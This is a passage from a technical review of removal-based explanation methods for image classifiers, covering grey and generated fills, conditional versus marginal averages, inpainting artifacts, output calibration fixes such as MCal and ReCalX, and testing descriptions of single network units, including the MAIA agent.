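Layer masking also improved LIME's explanations of the plainly trained ResNet-50. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's ablation test, accuracy fell to 33.4 percent with explanations made by layer masking and to 60.9 percent with those made by grey fill, even though the test erased patches with grey.

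They also repeated their test with object-shaped holes. Of the three methods, layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy when the hole had the object's shape and the highest when they broke the mask up and moved the pieces. This suggests that ResNet-50 got less information from the outline under layer masking. Compared with flat fills, layer masking reduced accuracy more on sunglasses and obelisks and less on prairie grouse, as one would expect if it left no coloured silhouette.

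For tests of single units, layer masking has two advantages over token dropping. It works on individual pixels, so it can follow the outline of a small snout, and a CNN's filters still have activations at every visible position. But it still fills the region with padding, a blend of the surroundings that is recomputed in every layer, and a unit near the border responds partly to that blend. Small holes can also disappear as the grid gets coarser. In ResNet-50's last layers, one position corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels of the photo, so a 20-pixel snout may leave no masked position, and the masking then affects the deepest units only through the padding in earlier layers. Balasubramanian and Feizi measured class predictions, so how much this affects individual units remains to be tested.

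## Filling the region with generated content

Skipping a region shifts a transformer's attention to other tokens and can delete the positions where a unit was active. An inpainting model avoids both problems by painting new content into the region, so the network receives a complete image with no flat patch. If the model hides the dog's snout by painting a ball in its mouth, the result may be close to x*, the unavailable natural photo without the snout. But the region could plausibly contain many things, and the measured fall depends on which one the model paints.

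### Which fills to average over

Since no single fill is correct, the usual ideal is an average over many. Let k be the kept pixels, B the content of the erased region, and E an average over possible values of B. Researchers disagree about which values to include:

- The conditional average, E[a(k, B) | k], covers fills that are plausible given the rest of the photo. On a dog's face, most of them would be snouts.
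- The marginal average, E[a(k, B)], covers fills drawn without regard to the rest of the photo, for example by copying the same region from random training photos. The dog's face might get a patch of sky or part of a bus.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, analyse 26 explanation methods that remove parts of the input. They argue for the conditional average because a classifier's output estimates a probability, and its output for an incomplete photo should too. Suppose half of the plausible fills give "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The probability of "dog" given only the kept pixels is then 0.5, which is the conditional average. They prove that no other way of extending the classifier to incomplete photos is consistent with the distribution of real photos. A grey fill would be consistent only if the missing region were always grey. Blur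 doesn't count as full removal in their framework, because the result still depends on the removed pixels.

The framework covers any number computed inside a network, including a unit's activation. But the proof assumes that the output estimates something about the world, such as the probability that the image contains a dog, and an activation may not. For a unit, the conditional average is just the best guess at its activation from the kept pixels alone.

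Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this is the wrong quantity for explaining a model. Their example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table gives the average output when both inputs are 1 and we remove some of them.

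| Inputs kept | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the conditional average, restoring x₂ raises the output by 0.5 if x₁ is missing and doesn't change it if x₁ is present. The Shapley value of x₂ is therefore 0.25, even though the function never uses x₂. With the marginal average, the Shapley value of x₂ is 0.

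If a removal test on the same table erases x₁, the only input that matters, the conditional average restores it from x₂ and the output stays at 1. With the marginal average, the output falls to 0.5.

Janzing and colleagues argue that because the inputs cause the output, we should measure an input's effect by changing it and leaving the others alone. Setting one input by hand breaks its usual link with the others, so the replacement values shouldn't depend on them. They also tested both averages on linear models and found smaller errors with the marginal one. But they measured the errors against a formula that the marginal average reproduces exactly for linear models, so the experiment adds little to the argument.

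Whether a model relies on a concept is a causal question, which favours the marginal average. However, the marginal average in the example evaluates f at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a combination that never occurs in the data. This is harmless for a known formula, but a trained network would receive off-distribution inputs, such as a dog's face with a bus in the middle. A patch of the average colour, which Blücher and colleagues also class as a marginal fill, is off-distribution too. The dispute continues in *cc-Shapley* (2026), which argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

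### From GANs to diffusion models

Nobody can compute the conditional average exactly for photos, so researchers approximate it with image generators. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, built one into FIDO, a method that looks for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a prediction:

1. Give every pixel a probability of being erased, starting at 0.5.
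2. Draw several masks at random using these probabilities.
3. Have the generator fill the erased pixels in each masked photo.
4. Adjust the probabilities to keep the class score high with fewer original pixels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 batches, which takes about a minute per photo.

A generator needs to know which pixels are missing, so FIDO's masks, unlike Fong and Vedaldi's, either keep a pixel or erase it.

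The generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make realistic images by competing with a second network that tries to distinguish them from real ones. When Chang and colleagues erased random pixels from 1,000 photos, ResNet gave the correct class a higher probability when the GAN filled the gaps than when they were filled with average colour, blur or noise. This suggests that the GAN's fills cause a smaller artifact but, as with a high R-OMS, the generator may have redrawn what was erased.

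They also ran a deletion test on 1,533 photos, filling the erased pixels with the GAN at every step. FIDO's maps needed the fewest erased pixels to lower the class score by a given amount. The researchers acknowledge that using the same GAN to make and test the maps may have helped. Maps made with two other context-based fills also beat those made with average colour, blur or noise, so the match between generator and test can't explain the whole advantage.

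Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, put the same GAN into three older methods: LIME, Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square, and a modified version of Fong and Vedaldi's mask search. When they slid a 53-by-53-pixel square across 1,000 photos, a grey square outside the object's bounding box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted one changed it by 0.04. Since the object was still visible, much of the extra change with grey was probably an artifact. In LIME, the classifier labelled about a fifth of the images with grey regions as jigsaw puzzles, mazes or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). With inpainting, its predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

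Agarwal and Nguyen then erased the birds from 1,000 photos along their outlines. A classifier that had recognised 92.3 percent of the intact birds still gave the correct species for 26.4 percent of the photos when the birds were blurred, 13.3 percent when they were replaced with grey and 8.9 percent when they were inpainted. The figure was lowest with noise, at 4.4 percent, but the noise itself may have caused part of that drop.

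Inpainting improved LIME's score in a standard deletion test on ImageNet from 0.136 to 0.117 (lower is better). The test set pixels to zero, so it had its own artifact. On average, LIME's maps also varied less between runs with inpainting, but on photos of birds and medium-sized objects they varied less with grey fill.

The GAN worked much better when the object was removed than when the background was. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only a bird and had the GAN fill in everything around it, feathers and beaks appeared in the background. FIDO can require such fills because it keeps as little of the photo as possible.

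Most newer work uses diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, describe how such a model can fill a region. At every step t, the program combines two images:

xₜ = m·(original photo with noise added) + (1 − m)·(generated image)

The amount of noise added to the photo matches the amount left in the generated image. The model then removes some noise from the combined image, and the process repeats until none is left. Because the kept pixels are present at every step, the model can adapt the fill to them.

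Ademi and colleagues use this kind of inpainting only for comparison. Their main method lets the generator vary the whole photo and measures how much each segment changed. They argue that filling randomly chosen segments rarely changes correlated features together. For instance, a dog's eyes and snout may be in different segments, and whichever stays visible constrains what the generator paints for the other. Varying the whole photo avoids this problem but loses the controlled comparison in which only the snout changes.

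### Painting in the classifier's second choice

Diffusion models can also follow text prompts. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use this to score attribution maps. They replace the pixels that a map ranks highest with content from the classifier's second-choice class:

1. Make an attribution map for the predicted class and shrink it so that each value covers a patch 16 pixels wide.
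2. Erase the top-ranked patches, starting with 10 percent of the image and increasing to 50 percent.
3. At each level, have Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, fill the gap, with the name of the second-choice class as the prompt.
4. If the classifier now predicts that class, give the map a score w between 0 and 1. Otherwise, give it 0.
5. Average the scores at each level over all the photos.

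Computing w requires a new map that explains the second-choice class in the altered photo. The value of w is the share of the map's top pixels that were either repainted or already ranked highly for that class in the original photo. If 70 of the 100 top pixels were repainted and 10 others had ranked highly before, w is 0.8. This is meant to confirm that the repainting caused the change.

Because the new class must be a specific one, a map gets no credit when the altered photo is classified as something unrelated, such as a jigsaw puzzle. To see how well each test distinguishes real maps from random ones, Cohen and colleagues rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the difference between the average attribution method's score and a random map's.

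| Fill used in the test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Second-choice inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Inpainting produced the largest gap for all three CNNs but had no advantage over blur on a vision transformer. The AlexNet model distinguished only cats from dogs, so its second choice was the other animal.

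The older tests also ranked SmoothGrad first on the CNNs, while inpainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method. Cohen and colleagues suggest that off-distribution effects had raised SmoothGrad's scores because its maps highlight scattered pixels. However, their test may favour smooth maps, because they reduce every map to coarse patches to avoid isolated pixels, which Stable Diffusion handles poorly.

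When the tests disagreed, the 22 participants in a user study overwhelmingly preferred the maps that ranked first with inpainting. This shows that people found those maps convincing, but the maps could still misidentify what the network used.

The test adds evidence as well as removing it, which is a bigger problem for concept reliance. If Stable Diffusion paints a convincing wolf over part of a dog, the prediction may change to "wolf" even if the erased pixels hardly mattered. The weight w can't rule this out, because it only measures where the evidence for "wolf" is in the edited image. It also relies on a map from the method under test. Cohen and colleagues erased no more than 50 percent of each photo, because beyond that the generator often added another object. They also had to leave out classes that Stable Diffusion couldn't draw recognisably, which left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes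 for ResNet-50. A unit has no second-choice class, so a researcher would have to choose the replacement content another way.

### Removing seals from drone photos

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to a plain removal test. They studied a network that detects harbour seals in drone photos of Glacier Bay, using the 44 of their 76 test photos in which it detected a seal with at least 0.40 confidence.

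They first compared four inpainting models and chose Stable Diffusion, because LaMa and FLUX.1 often left unrealistic or incomplete fills and SDXL's quality varied. They judged the models only by eye and ran the detector only on Stable Diffusion's fills, so the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of generator affects the detector.

They then replaced the seals with ice or water. The flip rate, the share of photos in which the detector no longer found any seal, was 82 percent (36 of 44). The confidence drop, the average fall in the detector's highest confidence per photo, was from 0.696 to 0.108, with a missing detection counted as zero. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues describe 0.108 as the average for the eight photos that still had detections, but those detections all had confidence above 0.40, so it must be the average over all 44 photos. The eight remaining detections therefore averaged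 about 0.59, not far below the original confidence.

In those eight cases, the detector may have responded to the surroundings, or the generator may have left or painted something like a seal. For the other 36, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the seals' form. Removing the seals doesn't establish that on its own, because it also removed their colour and texture, and the study had no control erasure to measure the effect of the inpainting itself.

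They also tried the reverse, pasting the intact seals onto 15 kinds of generated background. The detector missed the seals in only 6.4 percent of the 660 resulting images. Together, the two tests suggest that the detector relies mainly on the animals and much less on the ice around them.

### How a generated fill goes wrong

When someone masks an object to remove it, a generated fill may put another object in its place (Jeon, 2025, *ControlFill*). One reason is that some inpainting models are trained on masked regions paired with descriptions of objects, so they treat every gap as containing one (*Refaçade*, 2025). The new object can then affect the response. When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues asked for boats instead of seals, the detector classified 10 of the 20 plausible boats they got as seals. Similarly, a snout unit could stay active because the fill contains a brown ball, or its activation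 could drop because the fill contains an object that suppresses it.

Small differences between fills can change the result. In one photo, one fill produced no detection, while a similar-looking fill produced one with a confidence of 0.45. Part of this difference comes from the 0.40 threshold, which the second fill only just passed. A unit's activation has no such threshold, but it could still vary between fills that look alike.

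Traces of the removed object can remain outside the mask. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *OmniPaint* that object masks usually leave out shadows and reflections. If a dog is erased but its shadow stays on the lawn, a unit may respond to the shadow, or the shadow may lead the generator to put a dog back. Yu and colleagues trained their model to remove these traces too, using about 3,000 pairs of real photos taken before and after someone physically removed an object. Enlarging the mask to cover the shadow is simpler, but it also erases more of the lawn.

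A model that corrects shadows has to change pixels outside the object's mask, and Yu and colleagues say that theirs may adjust the surroundings. Cohen and colleagues enlarge each photo to 512 by 512 pixels for Stable Diffusion and then shrink it to 224 by 224, which can unintentionally alter the whole image slightly. In one of the seal photos, removing a seal raised the detector's confidence in its neighbour. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues attribute this to context, but a slight change to the neighbour's pixels could also have contributed. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask prevents such changes but may leave a visible seam.

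For a concept-removal test, the most serious failure is that the generator paints the concept back in. *CLIPAway* (2024) reports that diffusion models may replace a removed object with another version of it, even when the prompt asks for "background". *SmartEraser* (2025) attributes this to the usual practice of hiding the region, which leaves the model without direct information about what to remove. For example, a gap between a dog's eyes and chin strongly suggests a snout. If the generator paints one, the unit's activation will barely change, and the researcher may conclude that the unit doesn't rely on snouts.

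Researchers can also mistake the response to one generated fill for the conditional average. Covert and colleagues explain that it is only a one-sample estimate of that average. Suppose 95 percent of the plausible fills contain a snout, and a unit's activation is 10 with a snout and 2 without. The conditional average is 9.6, but any single fill gives either 10 or 2. Even with ten fills, there is a 60 percent chance that all of them contain a snout. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, which makes their results repeatable but doesn't average over different fills. Chang and colleagues got poor maps from batches of fewer than four samples, though their samples varied in both mask and fill. Averaging requires computation in proportion to the number of fills.

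### When the surroundings predict the concept

Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem of the returning snout. In the example, the unit's activation depends entirely on the snout, yet the conditional average is only 0.4 below the original 10. If p is the probability that the surroundings imply a snout and d is the fall when there is none, the measured fall is

(1 − p)·d

With p = 0.95 and d = 8, the fall is 0.4. If the surroundings predicted a snout only half the time, the same unit would show a fall of 4. Two units that rely equally on their concepts can therefore show very different falls if one concept is easier to predict from its surroundings.

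Chang and colleagues expect their method to improve as generators do. Better generators should make fewer unnatural images, but they won't reduce this bias. A perfect generator would restore the snout as often as similar real photos contain one. The same thing happens in Janzing and colleagues' two-input example, where the conditional average restored x₁ from x₂.

Marginal fills mostly avoid the problem, because the same region of a random photo seldom contains a snout, but they produce unnatural images. A concept-removal test needs fills that suit the photo and also lack the concept:

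E[a(k, B) | k, no snout in B]

This is the average response to the possible versions of x*. For the unit in the example, the average is 2, so the response falls by 8. The fills would still have to hide the snout behind something, such as a ball or a hand.

One way to get fills without a snout is to generate many and discard those that have one. If 95 percent have one, each usable fill takes about 20 attempts. A larger mask makes the snout harder to predict, since a generator that has to replace the whole head can't use the eyes as a clue. But the test then measures reliance on the whole head.

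Prompts can also help. Some generators accept a negative prompt, which lists things to avoid, and Aghakishiyeva and colleagues included "seal" in their negative prompt for SDXL. Some researchers who test single units instead give an image editor written instructions for what to remove. With either method, someone still has to check that the concept is gone.

### Checking a fill

The most direct way to check whether a filled photo still contains the concept is to run a separate concept detector on it. The unit under test can't serve as this detector, because if a researcher discarded every fill that left the unit active, its activation would drop on the remaining fills whatever it relied on. A detector trained on similar data may share some of the network's mistakes, so it makes sense to look at a sample of the fills as well.

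Yu and colleagues' CFD score automatically checks a filled photo for unwanted objects. A segmentation program outlines everything in the photo, and the score penalises objects that lie entirely inside the erased region and differ from what is next to them. It also penalises a fill that doesn't match its surroundings. In the examples they show, an older quality score was almost the same for good and bad removals, while CFD separated them clearly. But CFD was designed for removing whole objects from a background. A newly painted snout may match the face around it well, so a snout detector is still needed even when the CFD score is good.

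Researchers should also generate several fills for each photo and report both the average activation and its spread. If the activation is 2 with one snoutless fill and 8 with another, the content of the fill matters about as much as the missing snout. Repeating the test with a second generator can reveal biases in the first, such as a tendency to fill every gap with an object. Agreement between the two generators is weaker evidence if they were trained on similar photos.

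The discarded fills can serve as a comparison. If the same generator paints a snout in some fills and not in others, a researcher can subtract the unit's average activation without a snout from its average with one. Both groups have generated pixels in the same region, so any artifact they share cancels. The effect of the balls and hands that hide the snout does not cancel, because they appear in only one group.

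## Training or calibrating the network to tolerate erased regions

Generated fills make the erased photo a more natural input for the network. Researchers can also keep a simple fill, such as black, and either train the network on partly erased photos or leave its weights alone and correct its class scores afterwards.

### Training on random masks

ROAR requires training new networks for every attribution method, and its masks can reveal the class. Training with random masks avoids both problems, because one network can be used for every method and a random mask contains no information about the photo.

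Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 this way, blacking out a random half of the patches in each training photo. This reduced the bias and made the ablation test for LIME informative, because erasing the patches ranked highest by the new network's own LIME explanation now changed predictions fastest. Before, erasing the top-ranked patches had changed predictions no faster than erasing random ones. But they warn that what holds for the new network may not hold for the original, which is the one they set out to explain.

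Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, avoid the substitute by recommending this kind of training for any model that researchers intend to explain. They studied text classifiers, and their reasoning differs from the usual argument that a fall might come from either the lost information or the unfamiliar input. They argue that this ambiguity doesn't arise for a single trained model, because replacing the words changed that model's prediction, and a model trained on the altered text would be a different model.

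Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tests it by replacing each word with a placeholder that never appeared in training. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the placeholder. No training example shaped that output, so it depends largely on the random starting weights and training settings.

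The usual distinction still makes sense for a unit, even without a second model, because the artifact is a difference between that unit's responses to two images.

Hase and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of each training text with half or most of its words removed at random, and keeps the original label. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact texts by only 0.7 percentage points on average. It reduced the accuracy lost when words were missing by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of what to put in place of the missing words then made almost no difference.

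The explanations often scored worse after this training. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, random search found words whose removal lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 55.8 points on average, but the trained model's by only 31.6. Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push confidence to an extreme, so the ordinary model's larger drop isn't a sign of a better explanation. The trained models may also have learned to rely on other words when some are missing, which would be a real change in the words they use.

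### Limiting the test to what the network has practised

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, start from the existing network and fine-tune a copy, which means training it a little further. They randomly erase up to a fraction β of each input during fine-tuning, and never erase more than that in the test. The test erases a random share α of the s highest-ranked pixels, where

α = min(α₀, βn/s)

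Here n is the number of pixels in the image and α₀ is the share the researcher would otherwise erase. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, β is 0.1, s is 400 and α₀ is 0.5. Without the limit, the test would erase 200 pixels, twice as many as were ever missing from the network's previous inputs. The limit lowers α to 0.25, so the test erases 100.

Zheng and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into an attribution map to get maps with a known order of quality, then checked whether each test recovered that order. The table gives the correlations for a ResNet when the test erases important pixels first. A value of −1 means the correct order and 1 means the reverse. CIFAR-100 contains tiny photos in 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

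| Original map and photos | Ordinary erasure | ROAR | Random partial erasure | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Random partial erasure, which uses the original network without fine-tuning, recovered the correct order in three of the four cases, so erasing fewer pixels seems to account for much of the improvement. Fine-tuning and the limit clearly helped only with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where ordinary erasure had nearly reversed the order. Noise breaks up Grad-CAM's solid areas, and scattered holes can do more damage than solid ones, which may explain why the noisier maps looked better.

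### More agreement between photos

Rankings of attribution methods often differ from one photo to the next. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tested whether training on partly hidden photos makes them more consistent. They ranked 12 methods separately for each photo and measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

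Alpha is 1 when rankings are identical and 0 when they agree only at chance level. Adding partly hidden photos to the training of a ResNet-50 raised alpha by an average of 0.061 across five image collections and eight tests. Adding a loss function that discourages overconfidence brought the gain to 0.067.

The results behind these averages vary widely. On photos of cars, the combined training raised alpha from 0.071 to 0.360 for a test that hides the most important regions, but lowered it from 0.606 to 0.496 for one that hides the least important. Training on partly hidden photos alone raised accuracy on such photos from 56.4 to 69.5 percent for cars, with almost no change on intact ones. For birds, accuracy rose from 44.1 to 57.2 percent on partly hidden photos but fell from 76.6 to 74.1 percent on intact ones.

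Higher agreement doesn't show that the rankings are correct, because a test that always favours smooth maps would also give consistent rankings. Gomez and Mouchère also based their training masks on the network's own feature maps, so the network could have learned to use the shape of the hidden area to predict the class.

To study a single unit, fine-tuning is a better starting point than training a new network, because the unit stays at the same position in the network and a researcher can check whether its activations on intact photos have changed. But training optimizes only for correct class predictions, so a hidden unit can keep responding to black squares if later layers learn to cancel its response. None of these experiments measured hidden units.

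### Correcting the class scores

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its logits, the raw class scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits z with

u = Wz + b

For m classes, W is an m-by-m table of weights and b is a list of m constants. The correction therefore has 6 adjustable numbers for two classes and 1,001,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

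To choose W and b, they collect pairs of a clean image x and an erased version x′. If c is the class that the network predicts for x, they minimise the cross-entropy

L(W, b) = average of [−u_c + ln Σ exp(uₖ)], with u = W·f(x′) + b

where f(x′) is the network's logits for the erased image. The loss is small when the corrected scores for the erased image give a high probability to the class predicted for the clean one.

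This loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The term −u_c is linear, ln Σ exp(uₖ) is convex, and u depends linearly on W and b, which preserves convexity. Any local minimum is therefore a global one, so the fitting can't get stuck at a worse solution. However, the clean prediction could still be the wrong target for the fit.

Take a network with two classes, "tumor" and "healthy", and two scans with black patches placed away from any tumour. The patches have pushed both scans' scores towards "healthy". If we leave W as the identity, which changes nothing, and set b to add 3 to the tumor score, we get:

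| Scan | Logits after erasure (tumor, healthy) | Probability of tumor | Corrected logits | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With tumour | 1, 2 | 0.27 | 4, 2 | 0.88 |
| Healthy | 0, 5 | 0.01 | 3, 5 | 0.12 |

Both scans now have the right label, and the average loss falls from 0.66 to 0.13. Adding 3 is the best shift for these two scans. If the fit could also change W, it would keep enlarging the scores and push the loss towards zero, a simple case of overfitting. Sridhar and colleagues warn of this risk when there are many classes and few examples, and suggest penalising large weights or restricting W to rescaling each class's score separately.

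The size of the shift depends on how much of the image is missing, so they recommend fitting a separate correction for each erased fraction. For images, they used steps of one sixteenth. A new image gets the correction fitted for the fraction closest to its own.

### How MCal compares with the other remedies

The table adds three methods to Sridhar and colleagues' comparison of black patches and attention masks on medical images. The chest X-rays come from the CheXpert dataset and the breast tissue images from BreakHis. A lower KL divergence means less bias.

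| Method | Brain MRI | CheXpert | BreakHis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches, no correction | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Average colour | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Attention mask | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Retraining on erased images | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| MCal, one correction per fraction | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

Retraining left about a tenth as much bias as MCal on brain scans, but MCal did better on the other two collections. The comparison somewhat favours MCal because it used a specialised correction for each erased fraction, while a single retrained network handled them all. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal typically does worse than retraining when it uses only one correction.

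The KL figures also reflect the fitting objective. Because b can shift each class's score, the best fit makes the average probability of every class on the erased training images equal to that class's share of the clean predictions. The KL measure counts predicted labels instead of averaging probabilities, but the two are closely related. Accuracy is a useful additional check, and on brain scans the corrected network's accuracy was at least comparable to the uncorrected network's at every fraction.

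### Is the bias superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artifact of the model's outputs rather than a deep flaw in how it represents images. Their results partly support this. A correction that receives only the logits can't restore information the logits have lost, so if it recovers the right labels, as in the example, the logits must still have contained enough information to tell the erased images apart.

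But a bias that can be corrected at the output may still originate in a much earlier layer. Suppose a hidden unit activates whenever the image contains black squares and adds 3 to the "healthy" score. Adding 3 to the "tumor" score cancels the unit's effect on the prediction, but the unit still responds to black squares.

The vision experiments also tested only transformers, on medical images with few classes. They didn't include a CNN on ImageNet, where Jain and colleagues found that erasing regions made the network label photos of many subjects as crossword puzzles. If two such photos produce the same logits, MCal has to give them the same label. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct this way in some kinds of model.

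### When the erased region held the evidence

MCal's target requires the label to stay the same when patches of the image are erased. This is reasonable when the patches cover background, but not when they cover the tumour.

Suppose 80 of 100 scans show a tumour, and the patches completely cover it in half of those. The network gives these 40 scans the same logits as the 20 healthy ones. Since two thirds of these 60 scans were labelled as tumours before erasure, the best fit gives all 60 a tumour probability of 0.67. This is a fair estimate of how likely the complete scan is to show a tumour, but a removal test is meant to measure the network's response to a scan without one, which should be "healthy". After the correction, covering the tumour doesn't change the predicted label, so the network appears not to rely on it.

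Accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because labelling the whole group of 60 "tumor" is right 40 times, while labelling it "healthy" is right only 20 times. The overcorrection resembles what happens when a generated fill restores an erased snout. In both cases, a good guess about the missing content hides the network's reliance on it.

### Correcting confidence without changing labels

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, address a different error, miscalibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. They found that erasing image regions often makes classifiers miscalibrated, which distorts explanations based on changes in probability.

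ReCalX divides all the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before softmax. It uses a separate temperature for each range of erased fractions, fitted to the true labels. For the tumor scan with logits of 1 and 2, a temperature of 2 raises the tumor probability from 0.27 to 0.38. No temperature can raise it above 0.5, because dividing by a positive number keeps the scores in the same order. ReCalX therefore preserves the network's decisions, but unlike MCal, it can't correct a flipped label.

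When erased regions were filled with zeros, ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error across all erased fractions from 0.418 to 0.013 for ResNet-50 and from 0.262 to 0.008 for a vision transformer. A single temperature fitted to intact images raised the transformer's error to 0.306. Before recalibration, filling the regions with blur instead of zeros gave a much smaller error for the transformer (0.037) but about the same error for ResNet-50 (0.416).

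Explanations also became more stable under tiny changes to the image, although a stable explanation can still be wrong. Decker and colleagues prove a limit on how far miscalibration can distort the explanation of a single image, but the limit is very loose. At 95 percent certainty, it allows an average squared error of at least 4.9 even with perfect calibration, while the squared error of Shapley values for a class probability can never exceed 4 because the values lie between −1 and 1.

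Neither correction carries over directly to a hidden unit. An activation isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated against accuracy. A researcher could copy MCal's approach and fit a scale and a shift that make the unit's activation on erased photos match its activation on intact ones. But the fit would have to use only erasures that miss the snout, because including erasures that cover it would cancel part of the drop in activation that the researcher wants to measure.

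## Removing a concept to test the description of a single unit

Instead of fitting a correction in advance, a researcher can measure the artifact in a unit's response directly on each photo. They erase a second region, one without the concept, and subtract the resulting fall in response from the fall caused by erasing the concept. Most systems that now describe units automatically skip this step. Some only generate pictures of the concept, and others remove or replace it without a control.

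### Concepts that excite a unit and concepts it needs

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* tests a description of a unit by having an image generator draw the proposed concept many times. It then measures the share of pictures that activate the unit above a threshold, set at the top 1 percent of the unit's activations on ordinary photos. The images that most activated one ResNet-18 unit had suggested two concepts. The unit exceeded its threshold on 98 percent of the pictures of a "curly dense coat" but on only 26 percent of the pictures of "small round beards", which suggests that the beard description was wrong.

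On ResNet-50, the method's descriptions had an average rate of 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for the best older method. Part of this lead comes from discarding concepts with a below-average rate and then recomputing the average. Without this step, the method's average was 73 percent.

A picture of a curly coat usually also shows a dog's eyes, snout and legs. A high rate shows that something in these pictures activates the unit, but the unit might respond just as strongly to a short-haired dog.

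A concept is sufficient for a unit if the unit is active whenever the concept is present. It is necessary if the unit can't be active without it. Generated pictures test whether a concept is sufficient, and removal tests whether it is necessary. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built 85 artificial units that help show the difference. Each is an object detector that looks for concepts given as text, so the correct description is known. Its activation is the detector's confidence. The table gives the expected results for three such units.

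| What the unit responds to | Description tested | Generated pictures of the concept | Photo with the concept removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | "stripes" | active | inactive |
| Trains or musical instruments | "trains" | active | inactive, unless the photo also shows an instrument |
| Dogs, but only with a leash | "dogs" | inactive, unless the generator adds a leash | inactive |

Stripes are both necessary and sufficient, whereas trains are only sufficient and dogs are only necessary. Neither test is enough alone, because testing with generated pictures would support the incomplete description "trains" and testing by removal would support the incomplete description "dogs".

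Removal can also make trains look necessary if none of the test photos shows an instrument. This could easily happen if a researcher tests only the unit's top images and these all show trains. The result therefore applies only to photos like the ones tested.

### Agents that edit images

Rott Shaham and colleagues used the artificial units to test MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments on a unit. MAIA is a language model that can also read images (GPT-4V), and it runs experiments by writing short Python programs. These can retrieve the 15 ImageNet photos that activate the unit most strongly, generate new pictures, edit pictures according to written instructions, and read the unit's activation. For each image, MAIA receives the unit's highest activation at any location and a map of where the unit responded.

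To test whether a unit responds to dogs, MAIA can generate an image of "a dog standing on the grass", have the editor replace the dog with a lion, and compare the unit's activations on the two images. MAIA is instructed to request replacements, never removals. For example, it should ask the editor to replace a bowtie with a plain shirt, which the editor handles better than removing the bowtie, though some edits still fail.

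Replacing one concept with another measures the difference between a unit's responses to the two. If a unit responds to any large furry animal, its activation will stay high when a lion replaces the dog. This shows that its activation doesn't depend on a dog being present, but not how the unit would respond without an animal. Trying several replacements, such as a lion, a bench and a bush, would narrow down what the unit responds to.

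MAIA starts from a generated picture instead of a real photo, so the unit's response can't change merely because one image came from a camera and the other from a generator. But only the edited picture has passed through a second model.

Rott Shaham and colleagues judged MAIA's finished descriptions by comparing each unit's activation on two sets of pictures, not by removing concepts. Another language model wrote prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and for neutral ones, such as a red bus. Across 100 units of ResNet-152, average activation was 3.50 on pictures that matched MAIA's descriptions and 1.33 on neutral ones. For MILAN, an older system that only describes a unit's top images, the figures were 2.99 and 1.42. A picture of a Venetian mask differs from one of a red bus in almost every way, so this comparison can't show which part of the description the unit needs.

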